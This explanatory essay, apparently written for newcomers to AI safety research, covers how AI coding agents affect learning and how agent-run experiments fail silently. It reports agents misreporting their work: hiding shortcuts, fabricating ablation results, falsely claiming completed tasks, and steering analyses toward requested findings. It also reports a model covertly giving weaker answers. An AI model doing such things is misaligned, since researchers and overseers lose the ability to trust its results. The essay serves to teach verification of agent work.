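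### Learning a new skill

Balepur and colleagues tested whether people understood one program. A newcomer also needs knowledge that carries over to the next project, and Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether AI help makes that knowledge harder to acquire. They recruited 52 people who programmed in Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Everyone worked on two short tasks, half of them without AI and half with a GPT-4o chat assistant that could write complete, correct solutions. They all then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

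According to Anthropic's summary of the study, people who had used the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those who had not. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points. The difference was statistically significant (Cohen's d = 0.74). Tamkin works at Anthropic and Shen did the research on a fellowship there, so the company's commercial interests can hardly explain an unfavourable result.

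The assistant did not save a significant amount of time on average, but everyone who had it finished the second task, while four of the 26 people without it did not. Some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing questions. A coding agent would probably be faster than a chat assistant, but Shen and Tamkin expect it would also reduce learning further, because users would need to think less about what to ask.

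The largest gap was on questions about finding and diagnosing errors. People who worked without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them alone, which seems to have taught them how. Such practice may be getting rarer. In Anthropic's analysis of Claude Code, the share of sessions devoted mainly to fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% in seven months. This is good for productivity, but a newcomer who relies on an agent may see few of the errors that earlier researchers learned from.

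Not everyone who used AI learned less. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the participants and sorted them by how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
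| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the more curious or capable participants may have asked more questions. Even so, the top and bottom halves of the table differ greatly. People who asked only about concepts scored about as well as those who worked without AI, and took a few minutes longer than those who left everything to the assistant. People who kept asking the assistant to fix their code were the slowest and learned the least.

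Other controlled studies have similar results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) concludes that AI repeatedly improves people's immediate work but leaves their later unaided ability unchanged or lower, depending heavily on how they use it. It also points out that records of AI use mostly show people applying skills they already have. This makes it hard to learn from Anthropic's data how newcomers develop, because a person could succeed in session after session without becoming more capable, and the success rate would look the same.

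### What a beginner should practise

These results bear on a disagreement about how people should enter AI safety research. BlueDot Impact, an organisation that trains people to work on AI safety, runs research projects of about 30 hours. Its article *Why you should vibe-code your AI safety research sprint project* advises participants to let AI write all the code. It argues that 30 hours is too short to learn both programming and research, and that the skill worth learning is research taste, which people develop by running many experiments and being surprised by the results. Writing code leaves less time for those experiments and for writing up the work so that others can respond to it.

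BlueDot accepts that participants must make sure the code runs the experiment they intended. It suggests they ask the same model to summarize the code, then keep asking questions until they are confident. It also considers working with coding agents a useful skill, since productive safety researchers already use them.

Rachel Thomas, co-founder of fast.ai, which teaches deep learning to programmers, is more worried about what people learn from their results. In *Breaking the Spell of Vibe Coding* (2026), she compares vibe coding to gambling. Psychologists use "flow" to mean complete absorption in a task that matches one's skills and gives clear feedback. Some slot machines produce a similar absorption with false feedback. For example, they play a celebratory sound when a player bets 20 cents and wins back 15, which is a loss. Thomas thinks a long stretch of AI-written code can have the same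 effect, because it looks like progress and people may not find out for weeks whether it works. She is writing about software and careers in general, and does not oppose using AI, which her own company uses every day.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. BlueDot says people should sometimes write their own code, and Thomas mainly objects to people abandoning their skills. The main question between them is whether a beginner who does not read the code gets feedback reliable enough to learn from.

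BlueDot's argument about time is well supported. Nobody becomes a competent programmer in 30 hours, and the BCG trial showed that people with little coding experience could do useful data work with AI help on the same day. Raffel saved a day or more in preparing his experiments, which suggests that the time saved in machine learning can be much greater than in Shen and Tamkin's short exercises. If a beginner loses only the ability to write Python from memory, relying on AI seems sensible.

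Shen and Tamkin's quiz tested understanding of concepts, reading code and finding errors, rather than writing code. A person needs the tested skills to supervise an agent, but people who handed over all the coding scored 39%. BlueDot's advice to ask questions is meant to prevent this, but the evidence on whether it works is mixed and very thin. In Shen and Tamkin's study, the two people who had the assistant write code and then asked about it scored 86%, higher than any other group. But in Balepur and colleagues' study, the six agent users who asked for explanations answered only 64% of the questions about their code correctly, about the same as students who just pasted in the instructions.

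One possible reason for the difference is how much they asked. In Balepur and colleagues' study, requests for explanations made up less than 5% of all prompts to the agent, or about one per person who made any. The researchers give the example of asking the agent to explain the whole project before any work begins. BlueDot recommends asking persistent questions about finished code, which is closer to what the two high scorers did. But the groups had only two and six people, so chance could explain the whole difference.

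BlueDot's advice that people keep asking until they feel confident is harder to defend, because confidence is a poor guide for someone who cannot judge the answers. The BCG consultants became more confident in ChatGPT after using it, including on problems it could not solve. The model may also describe what a program was supposed to do and overlook a mistake it also overlooked when writing the code, so a beginner needs checks that do not depend on its explanations.

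Thomas's strongest evidence is weaker than it looks. It is a 2025 study by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, in which developers thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. Balepur and colleagues note that METR's researchers have since acknowledged flaws in the study, including selection bias. It also tested experienced developers using early-2025 tools. And people don't always misjudge their own abilities. The people who used agents in Balepur and colleagues' study could tell that they understood less.

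Thomas's argument applies especially strongly to research, however, because a bad experiment is much harder to spot than a bad application. A beginner might train one model on each of two datasets and find that the models comply with 73% and 82% of unsafe requests. The beginner might then conclude that the second dataset is more dangerous and design the next three experiments around that idea. Fraser and colleagues got the same spread by changing only the random seed, so the beginner would be learning from noise while following BlueDot's advice to run many experiments and adjust their intuitions.

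None of the studies measured research taste, so nobody knows whether it grows faster when an agent writes the code. Running more experiments should help it grow if the beginner can tell which results to believe, so questions about method are more valuable than questions about syntax. A beginner could ask, for example, how much the result would change if the training run were repeated, or what else could have produced it. In Shen and Tamkin's study, asking about concepts took only a little longer than handing everything over to the AI.

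Trainees would probably ignore advice to write code by hand. In Shen and Tamkin's first trial run, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did so after explicit warnings. If people do this during a paid study, trainees are unlikely to avoid AI throughout a 30-hour project of their own. A training programme has a better chance of influencing what they ask the agent.

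## How do experiments written by agents go wrong unnoticed?

Newcomers can ask an agent better questions if they know which mistakes to look for. A crash wastes time, but it leaves no result for anyone to believe, and the agent can usually fix it. The mistakes that remain in a finished experiment tend to be silent errors, which produce a plausible number and so give neither the agent nor the user a reason to look again.

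*From FAIR to AWARE* (Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin et al., 2026) describes a typical case from Earth science. In another team's controlled test, an agent had to analyse the water balance of large river basins. It wrote the code and drew a polished figure with values within a few per cent of the correct ones, but it had not weighted each grid cell by the fraction that is land. The agent had a description of the data that covered this weighting, and nothing in the figure looked wrong.

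Silent errors also seem to be common in machine learning. In *Beyond Execution*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined 30 attempts by agents to reproduce published experiments. About 93% of the runs executed reliably, but only 13 of the 30 were free of shortcuts. In 16 runs the agent did only part of the work, in six it changed the experiment without reporting it, for example by training for fewer passes through the data, and in five it left out or replaced the core of the method. The researchers used their own auditing software to classify the runs, so the exact counts depend on it. They attribute many of the shortcuts to limited compute, which a newcomer with one cheap GPU would often face too.

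### Errors in the data and the prompts

A test should measure how well a model handles examples it has not seen. If test examples leak into the training data, the model can memorise the answers. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) measured the effect on models that look for security flaws in code. It used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flaws a model finds with the share of its warnings that are right. Adding 20% of the test set to the training data raised F1 by 0.08 to 0.11. A newcomer could easily mistake a gain of that size for evidence of a better method.

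Information about the answers can also reach a model in less obvious ways. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that takes a published paper and its code, tries to improve the method and writes a new paper. Its coding agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4. One of its tasks was to distinguish images in familiar categories from images of anything else. The standard test code processes the familiar images first and then the unfamiliar ones, so every batch contained only one kind. The agent adjusted each image's score using statistics from the whole batch, which made the adjustment depend on the right answer and improved the results. In practice the two kinds would arrive mixed, and the gain would disappear.

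Miyai and colleagues say that an expert would recognise this mistake immediately, but the agent often made it while trying to raise the score. They expect the problem to persist as agents improve. Newer models may follow more of each field's conventions, but an agent that keeps whatever raises the score will still keep some changes that exploit a flaw in the test.

The wrong prompt format can cause the opposite error, making an effect look weaker than it is. Chat models use special markers to show where each speaker's turn begins and ends, and these markers differ between model families. In *Chasing Emergent Misalignment, Part 2*, a blogger switched from Google's Gemma to Alibaba's Qwen but kept Gemma's markers in the training data. Training ran normally and the loss fell to about 1.38, because the model could still learn from the text between the markers. The blogger thought the mistake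 had probably weakened the effect they were trying to produce. Someone who missed it might have concluded that the effect did not exist.

When part of a program fails, agents sometimes replace it with something that lets the rest run. In one run that Yu and colleagues examined, the agent had to reproduce a system that finds relevant documents and then generates an answer from them. The answer generator failed, so the agent replaced it with a program that looked up exact matches in the text. The scores matched the expected ones, although no model had learned anything. In another run, the agent could not download a trained model, so it trained one from scratch, which made the comparison with the published result invalid.

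Jr. AI Scientist invented experiments when it wrote its papers. When an AI reviewer asked for more ablation studies, which remove one part of a method at a time to see how much it contributes, the writing agent often made up the results, and the reviewer then gave the paper a higher score. Telling the agent not to invent data was not enough. Giving it clear, detailed summaries of the real results helped more, but the final papers still described minor experiments that had never been run.

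Those papers are from 2025, and current models may invent less. An agent's work is still difficult to check if its data and code aren't kept. *Beyond the Text* (2026) examined 188 repositories produced by automated research agents, each of which should have contained a report, code and results. Of these, 92 had too little evidence to verify the work reliably, though some of their reports may be accurate.

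### Missing and unfair comparisons

An experiment can also lack the comparison needed to interpret its result. In *Research Robots*, Tekofsky describes how six AI models from 2025, with their own computers and a group chat, tried to run an experiment on people's trust in AI recommendations. They recruited 39 participants over two weeks but left the experimental condition out of the survey. Everyone answered the same questions under the same conditions, so the models could not measure any effect.

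The same mistake is easier to miss in machine learning. A report that a fine-tuned model complies with 30% of unsafe requests can look like a finding, even if the agent never tested the baseline or trained a control model.

More recent agents still neglect controls. *TruthInsightBench* (2026) scored four coding agents on open-ended research tasks. The agents earned 78% to 81% of the available marks for keeping evidence that others could trace, but only 11% to 16% for control testing, which included checking whether their analysis would also find a pattern in data that had none. They rarely set data aside for a final test or chose their criteria beforehand, even when the data allowed it.

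A weak baseline makes a new method look better than it is. Jr. AI Scientist had up to 50 attempts to improve its own method and stopped as soon as it beat the published one. It didn't try to improve the published method, which might have gained just as much from 50 attempts. It also didn't compare its method with any other methods. Miyai and colleagues acknowledge that some of its successes may have been due to chance. A fairer test would give both methods the same data, compute and number of attempts.

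Cutting an experiment down to fit a small budget can reverse its result. Yu and colleagues found small-scale runs in which simple networks outperformed U-Net, a well-known design for processing images, contradicting the original paper's main claim. The code was correct, but the agent had tested the method at a scale where its advantage did not appear.

### Conclusions stronger than the numbers

Even a sound experiment can be too small for the conclusion an agent draws from it. Suppose the agent gives two models 100 unsafe requests each, and they comply with 50% and 60%. It reports that the second model is less safe. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much the gap would typically vary from one sample of requests to another, is

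√(0.5 × 0.5/100 + 0.6 × 0.4/100) = 0.07

Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 14 percentage points. With a gap of 10 points, the plausible range therefore runs from 4 points against the first model to 24 points against the second, which is compatible with no difference. With 400 requests per model, the margin would fall to about 7 points. If both models received the same requests, comparing their replies request by request might narrow it further. But neither method accounts for the differences between training runs that Fraser and colleagues found.

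Agents can also produce false positives by running many comparisons. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if, with no real effect, chance would produce one at least as extreme no more than 5% of the time. If an agent runs 20 independent comparisons and none has a real effect, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. An agent can easily run that many in an evening by trying different prompts, settings and groups of questions. If it reports only the best result, the user may see a significant finding without knowing about the other 19 comparisons.

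A common remedy is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With a threshold of 0.25% for each of the 20 comparisons, the chance of at least one false positive falls back to about 5%. This works only if someone knows how many comparisons the agent made or would have made.

In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) tested how far agents exceed the 5% rate. They created data with no real effects and asked four leading agents for "one compelling, defensible finding". The share of reports containing a significant result ranged from 54% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 98%, with GPT-6.1-Sol at 88%. The request encouraged the agents to search, so a narrower one would probably produce fewer false findings, but a newcomer who wants something to write up might well ask for a compelling result.

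The agents sometimes corrected for multiple comparisons, but this did not solve the problem because they chose which comparisons to count after seeing the data. Their descriptions of their own work were also unreliable. In an analysis of real data on immigration and welfare, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to limit its search. But when the researchers reran it on different parts of the data, it chose the same analysis 2.42 times as often where that analysis gave a significant result as where it did not.

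Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, separated an agent's choice of method from its final verdict. They ran Claude Code and Codex 20 times each on the question of whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Earlier, 73 teams of human researchers had analysed the same data and reached widely differing estimates.

The agents varied their methods at least as much as the humans did. Claude Code produced 1,058 estimates and Codex 359, mostly in line with the human ones. In both cases, most estimates were compatible with no effect. Claude Code concluded that the data supported the hypothesis in two of its 20 runs, and Codex in three.

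The researchers then told the agents to try other defensible methods and pick the results that best fitted the hypothesis. Claude Code's support for the hypothesis rose from 10% to 90%, but its estimates hardly changed. The share that were significant in the predicted direction rose from 19% to 26%, which was within the margin of error. Codex's support rose only from three runs to five.

Claude Code mostly reached its new verdict by leaving the decision rule out of its plans. In the neutral runs, some plans set a strict standard, such as requiring at least four of six estimates to be negative and significant. After the new instruction, 12 of the 20 plans had no rule, and at least ten of those 12 runs ended in support. Nine of the neutral plans also had no rule, but only two of those runs ended in support. The missing rule left the agent free to follow the instruction, but did not produce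 the biased verdict by itself.

Merely telling the agents that the researcher believed the hypothesis had little effect. The number of runs supporting the hypothesis rose from two to five for Claude Code and from three to four for Codex, and chance could explain both changes. A user who mentions a hunch may therefore do less harm than one who asks for evidence in its favour. The study tested two agents on one question outside machine learning, so these rates may not apply elsewhere. But any experiment that produces several scores leaves similar room for interpretation. A user who reads only the agent's summary would not see that the estimates had stayed the same.

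### A bug or a finding?

In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that models fine-tuned on insecure code also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. The blogger who later mixed up the prompt formats had earlier tried to repeat this result, in *Replication of Betley et al. (2025)*. They fine-tuned a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on the original 6,000 examples, using LoRA and compressing its weights to four bits each to save memory. They also trained a control model on secure code. Each model answered each of 85 questions 25 times, and GPT-4o scored the answers for misalignment.

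| Model | Answers graded as misaligned | Answers containing code |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 3% | 0.3% |
| Fine-tuned on secure code | 12% | 54% |
| Fine-tuned on insecure code | 18% | 57% |

Misaligned answers rose sixfold between the first and last rows, which on their own made the replication look successful. But the fine-tuned models were answering ordinary questions with programs. When asked how to make money quickly, for example, the model trained on insecure code wrote a web application. GPT-4o often graded such answers as misaligned because the code had security holes. Once the blogger removed the answers that contained code, most of the difference between the two fine-tuned models disappeared.

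The main problem was what the grader counted, and a larger sample would not have corrected that. With 2,125 answers per model, the formula used above gives a margin of only about 2 points on the 6-point gap between the fine-tuned models. The true margin is wider because the 25 answers to each question are not independent.

The blogger suggests that the effect may not have appeared because compressing the weights interfered with training, because LoRA changes too little of the model, or because compute was limited. They conclude that the effect is fragile and that compression and LoRA's rank matter. The experiment does not support that conclusion, because they did not vary either compression or rank while keeping everything else the same.

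Other evidence counts against the LoRA explanation. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports the effect with LoRA at rank 1, the lowest possible, although with different training data. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* also found the effect to be robust. The failed replication might still be due to compression, some feature of that model or an undiscovered bug, but the published results are not enough to tell which.

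The blogger next tried a small Gemma model without compression, and none of its 40 answers were misaligned. That result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. The blogger then learned that Gemma models had shown the effect less than others in earlier research. Without knowing that, the blogger could not have told whether the model was resistant or the experiment was broken.

Surprise is a poor guide to whether a result is real. Experts surveyed before they knew about emergent misalignment failed to predict it, so a strange result can be real. An expected result can just as easily come from a bug, and people have less reason to investigate it. A newcomer who looks for errors only after a disappointing result will tend to miss the errors that produce exciting results.

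### Checks that do not require reading code

Many newcomers cannot find such errors by reading the code. Even the trained students in Balepur and colleagues' study understood less of their code when an agent had written it. But newcomers can ask the agent for evidence besides the code.

**Before testing a new idea, the user can ask the agent to reproduce a published result** with the same model, data and scoring. The blogger could have started with a small model that was known to show emergent misalignment, then changed one thing at a time. If the effect had disappeared after compression, compression would have been the likely cause. This check misses errors in whatever the new experiment adds. An agent that knows the published number may also adjust the experiment until its result matches. The run in which a text lookup replaced a language model shows that matching scores are not enough.

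In a **label-shuffling test**, the agent randomly reassigns the correct answers among all the examples before dividing them into training and test sets, then reruns the experiment. The model should now do no better than guessing. If it does better, test examples have probably leaked into training with their answers attached. The test can miss duplicates that were already in the data, because shuffling may give the two copies different answers. It would also miss Jr. AI Scientist's error if the agent shuffled the answers after scoring the images. To catch that error, the agent would have to mix familiar and unfamiliar images in each batch.

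To compare two models, the agent can instead shuffle the model labels on the replies a thousand times and count how often the gap is at least as large as the real one. In the example of 50% against 60%, shuffling produces a gap that large about one time in five. This tests whether chance could explain the gap, but it cannot detect a faulty grader.

Before looking at the average grade, the user asks for 50 randomly chosen prompts with their complete replies and grades, and reads them. Reading the replies would have shown that the fine-tuned Qwen models were writing programs. It also exposes crude automatic graders. *The Engineering Foundations in Empirical AI Safety* describes a script that recognises refusals by the word "cannot" and so marks "I will not help you" as unsafe. But reading replies may not reveal that the training data contain test questions, because each reply can look normal.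 It can also miss rare errors, since an error that affects 2% of replies has a 36% chance of not appearing among 50.

The agent should train the model several times with new random seeds and report every result, as Fraser and colleagues did with five runs. The user needs to ask for repeated training explicitly, because an agent might train once and only generate new replies from the same model. New seeds won't expose an error that occurs in every run. Jr. AI Scientist's batch adjustment would probably have raised the score each time, and the consistency would have made the false gain more convincing.

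**The user can fix the analysis in advance** by writing down the question, the comparison, the main score, the number of runs and what result would count as support before the agent sees any results. Analyses the agent adds later can still go in the report, labelled as exploratory. Gunsilius and colleagues agree that a complete plan would prevent an agent from choosing its analysis to suit the data, but they think it gives up much of the flexibility that makes agents useful. A plan also does not correct a badly chosen score. The agent may depart from the plan, so the user has to compare the final report with it. In Alizadeh and colleagues' study, Claude Code ran more analyses than planned in every neutral run.

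Gunsilius and colleagues offer an alternative for users who want the agent to explore. They rerun the agent on smaller samples of the data, then divide how often it chooses the same analysis when the result looks favourable by how often it chooses it overall. They multiply the reported p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no effect, by this ratio. If the agent chooses the analysis twice as often when the result looks favourable, a p-value of 0.03 becomes 0.06 and is no longer significant. In simulations, this brought the rate of false findings close to 5%. But the method requires many agent runs and assumes that the agent's code does what the agent reports.

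**A second agent can rebuild the experiment.** The user gives a fresh agent the written description, but not the code or results, and compares the two outcomes. A difference can reveal a gap in the description rather than a mistake. When Alizadeh and colleagues asked agents to reproduce a published study, the agents matched its numbers exactly when they had the original code, but almost never from the description of the methods alone. With only the description, Claude Code matched the direction and significance of 69% of the results and Codex 78%. The published paper had left out several decisions, such as how to treat a number that stood for a missing answer about income.

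Agreement between agents is also weaker evidence than it appears, because two agents can make the same mistake. In Alizadeh and colleagues' main experiment, Claude Code and Codex chose methods that were more similar to each other's than to those of human researchers. On a scale where 1 means identical choices, their typical similarity was 0.55, compared with 0.38 between Claude Code and humans and 0.45 between Codex and humans. Using models from two companies is probably better than using one model twice, but both models may have learned the same bad practice.

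A second agent can audit the first one's work. It should have the complete record, including failed runs, because *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) found that auditing agents identified errors less accurately when they worked from other systems' less complete outputs. An agent's own claim of success is a poor substitute for an audit. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes an agent that claimed to have completed all eight of its tasks, although none of the results passed verification. The false claims stopped only when the software required evidence before accepting a claim.

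Users can prevent some errors by telling the agent to use established evaluation software instead of writing its own. In tests that Kuznetsov and colleagues cite, restricting agents to validated tools raised the share of hydrology tasks they solved at the first attempt from about 5% to 82%, though there were only seven tasks. But good tools cannot ensure that a comparison makes sense. In one of the team's own projects, an agent subtracted a reconstruction of past weather from a climate model's forecast and treated the difference as climate change. Part of the difference was the model's usual bias, which the agent could have removed by subtracting the same model's simulation of the past instead. Both datasets were correct and the subtraction ran without an error, so the team noticed the mistake only when they reviewed the work.

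## What still needs mathematics, systems knowledge, compute or judgement?

Checks like these can expose a faulty experiment, but a sound experiment can still be too expensive to run or not worth running. Agents now do much of the mathematics and systems work that people used to have to do for research. They have done less to reduce the cost of compute, and they are weakest at deciding what to test and judging how much a result matters.

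### Mathematics

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. Many came with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check whether each step of a proof follows from the steps before it. Few newcomers to machine learning could have written any of these proofs.

OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and affected two related papers, and that the company revised 14 others. The three withdrawals are a small share of the total, but they reflect only the errors that OpenAI found within a day. A company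 representative said that OpenAI had released about half of the results without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

The release also gives little information about how often such a model succeeds. OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. A newcomer who asks an agent for one particular proof can't pick out the best results from thousands of problems, as OpenAI did.

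People still have to vouch for a model's proofs. OpenAI says in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that its model produced the arguments, while its staff helped prepare the manuscripts and translate the proofs into Lean. The staff also took responsibility for the proofs' correctness, which a newcomer cannot honestly do for an argument they do not understand.

Lean removes some of this difficulty, because a person can trust a checked proof without following every step. But someone still has to read the theorem and decide whether it is the right one. Suppose a newcomer tests a safety filter on 299 unsafe requests and it catches them all. An agent can prove that the filter misses less than 1% of unsafe requests, with 95% confidence, because a filter that missed 1% would catch all 299 less than 5% of the time:

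0.99²⁹⁹ = 0.0495

The proof is correct, and Lean would accept it, but it assumes the test requests are a random sample of those the filter will receive. Attackers search for requests that get through, so the theorem gives no guarantee against them. The user needs very little algebra to notice this, but has to read the assumptions and know how people attack filters.

Most experiments with language models need ordinary statistics rather than new theorems, and an agent can calculate the statistics if the user knows what to ask for.

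### Systems knowledge

Agents have improved quickly at getting experiments to run. In *From Reproduction to Replication*, Kim, Wilf and colleagues (2025) removed functions from the code of published machine-learning papers and asked agents to rewrite them and reproduce the results. The best agent passed 36.5% of the tests with one function missing, but only 9.6% with two missing. Each agent had at most 30 minutes and $1 of model use.

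A year later, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents a research question, rented GPUs and several days to work. The agents wrote the code, ran hundreds of experiments and fixed problems with the machines. When four rented GPU machines kept crashing because a system directory was missing, an agent found the cause and repaired it. The researchers had to fix only one technical fault, a bug in the harness. Before the runs, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about it had expected an agent to get stuck in errors it couldn't resolve.

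The largest experiments described in the study used three GPUs, so it provides little evidence about training across many machines. A large model can need many GPUs just to fit in memory. Ordinary fine-tuning commonly stores about 16 bytes for each weight, including the extra values that LoRA mostly avoids. A model with 7 billion weights therefore needs about 112 gigabytes, more than the 80 gigabytes available on a large A100 GPU. A model with 70 billion weights needs about 1,120 gigabytes, or at least 14 such GPUs, before counting the intermediate results of each calculation.

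When a run uses several GPUs, the software has to divide the model or the data among them and combine their results after every step. Failures also become routine in large runs. If a GPU fails once in 50,000 hours on average, a ten-hour job on one GPU will almost certainly finish, but a run on 1,000 GPUs will stop about every 50 hours. Someone has to make sure the run can restart without losing much work.

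Moving to several GPUs can also change an experiment without causing a crash. Fraser and colleagues updated their models after every 64 examples, which gives about 229 updates in one pass through 14,624 examples. If an agent runs the same script on eight GPUs and leaves the setting at 64 per GPU, each update uses 512 examples and one pass gives only about 29 updates. With the same learning rate, the model will probably change less and may lose less of its safety training. A newcomer who used eight GPUs only for the larger of two models could easily conclude that larger models are better at retaining their safety training.

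Most newcomers can avoid these problems by using small models and LoRA, but their results may not hold for the largest models, which are often the ones safety researchers most want to understand.

### Compute and access to models

A newcomer can fine-tune a small model for less than a dollar at the Hugging Face prices given earlier. Larger projects cost more, and the agent can cost more than the GPUs.

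| Work | What the figure covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One paper by AI Scientist, an automated research system | Generating the paper | About $15 |
| Fine-tuning a model of 7 billion weights on two datasets, five times each | Ten runs on an A100 at $10 to $15 each, without the agent | $100 to $150 |
| One of OpenAI's ten earlier proofs | Use of the model | Under $2,000 |
| One research project in the study by Kirgis and colleagues | Budget for the agent, without GPUs | Up to $3,000 |

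The $15 figure for The AI Scientist comes from *AI for Auto-Research*, a survey of the field by Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026). They warn that such systems still invent results and miss hidden errors, so $15 buys a manuscript whose findings may be wrong. The figure for the proofs also understates what a newcomer would spend, because it covers only problems that the model solved. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

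Few newcomers would spend $3,000 on an agent. Many pay for a monthly subscription instead, which limits both the bill and how much work the agent can do. OpenAI and Anthropic also offer their models only in certain countries. Models that anyone can download avoid that restriction, but the user has to pay for a GPU to run them.

Some developers also restrict what their newest models will do. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it disclosed in the technical documentation that the model would give deliberately weaker answers to some requests about developing advanced language models, without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After researchers protested, the company apologised and said it would make the restriction visible (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

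A hidden restriction in a coding assistant could be especially harmful to newcomers, who could mistake a deliberately weak experiment for evidence that the idea had failed. An expert might notice that the assistant's answer was unusually poor.

Anthropic still blocks a "narrow set" of tasks on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, according to its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. Examples include infrastructure for training across many machines, the design of AI chips and low-level code for certain unusual chips. By default, a less capable Opus model answers the blocked request and the user sees a notice. People who use Fable through Anthropic's programming interface have to set up this switch themselves.

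Fine-tuning a small model on one GPU is not among the examples, so most newcomers should rarely run into this block. But the automatic checks can make mistakes, and they examine the files and search results that the model reads, so a request could fail because of something in a downloaded repository that the user has never opened. Newcomers interested in AI safety may run into Fable's cybersecurity restrictions more often, since Anthropic expects those to interrupt even routine security work.

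### Judgement

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on questions that, unlike those in autoresearch, have no score to improve. They chose two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the findings. They gave an agent the main question from each paper and asked some of that paper's authors, who had already spent months on the problem, to grade its answer.

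Both agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had to produce a paper good enough for a top conference. Each had six days, including a one-day extension, along with $3,000 for using the model, GPU time and internet access. The original authors wrote the questions without hinting at a promising approach and helped set budgets large enough for a serious attempt. The agents could ask other AI systems for reviews and revise their papers in response.

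The authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, one scored 2 and the other scored 1.

One agent had to find out whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality through its weights. For example, if they fine-tune a model to be more cheerful, they can treat the change in its weights as a "cheerful" direction and add more or less of it to the model. The agent planned to spend 42 hours exploring three methods, but it got some encouraging results from the first and settled on it after only five hours.

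The agent worked with five traits, such as formal and cheerful, and gave no good reason for choosing them. To measure a trait, it mainly counted how many of the model's words were on a list for that trait. This is close to circular, because a model trained on cheerful text will use more cheerful words. When it gave an existing method the same training budget, the agent's own method was no better.

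David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, who reviewed the paper, called its experiments and methods "bizarre". He asked what the new method let anyone do that they couldn't do already. He also asked for a missing control, a comparison of the agent's trait directions with the change produced by fine-tuning on ordinary instructions. The agent had compared them with random directions, which is too weak a test. In a space of a million dimensions, the cosine similarity between two random directions is typically about 0.001, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Almost anything that two fine-tuned models have in common would produce a higher similarity, even if it had nothing to do with personality.

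The other agent worked on models that make predictions from data in tables, such as patient records. These models can become less accurate when new data differ from their training data, and the correct answers may not be available for months. The agent had to design an alarm that used information from inside the model to detect a harmful loss of accuracy without those answers.

The agent tried six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. It then argued in a paper that no internal signal could do better than methods that ignore the model's workings. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, who co-wrote the original paper, called this "proof by example", since a few signals failing doesn't show that all of them would.

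The agent offered an alarm that used only the model's predictions, but Nguyen thought it largely copied published methods. The alarm scored 0.76 on data the agent had altered and 0.60 on real changes, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Small tests make it easy to reject a good idea. Suppose a new method is right 75% of the time and the old one 70%. If an agent tests each on a separate set of 50 examples, the better method will score no higher about one time in three. With 1,000 examples each, this happens less than 1% of the time. Before abandoning the idea, an experienced researcher would ask whether the test was large enough to detect the effect.

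The agents also did some things well besides engineering. Both graders were impressed by how thoroughly the agents had searched the literature, and thought their first ideas resembled the human teams' starting ideas. The agents also reported failures honestly. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which a subordinate agent had misreported a result, but the main agent caught each one before it reached the final paper. That is a clear improvement on Jr. AI Scientist, which invented whole experiments.

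The agents could not act on criticism. In the agents' own review rounds, the AI reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the objections that the experts later made. But the reviews mixed serious faults with trivial ones, and the agents responded mainly by adding caveats and making smaller claims. Africa observed that one agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". Neither agent started again, although both had spent less than half of their $3,000.

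A newcomer supervising these projects would have had the same reviews, and might not have known which objections were fatal either. Much of research taste is judging how serious each objection is. A researcher with good taste can tell that hand-picked traits undermine a whole paper while an unclear paragraph does not, and that starting again is better than adding another caveat.

Taste also helps people notice when a result matters. The personality agent found that training a model only on the style of misaligned answers did not make it behave harmfully. Africa thought this might be significant because research on emergent misalignment would lead people to expect otherwise. But he also suspected that the agent got this result because its datasets were small and home-made. He knew the earlier work, so he could see both why the result was interesting and why it needed a better test.

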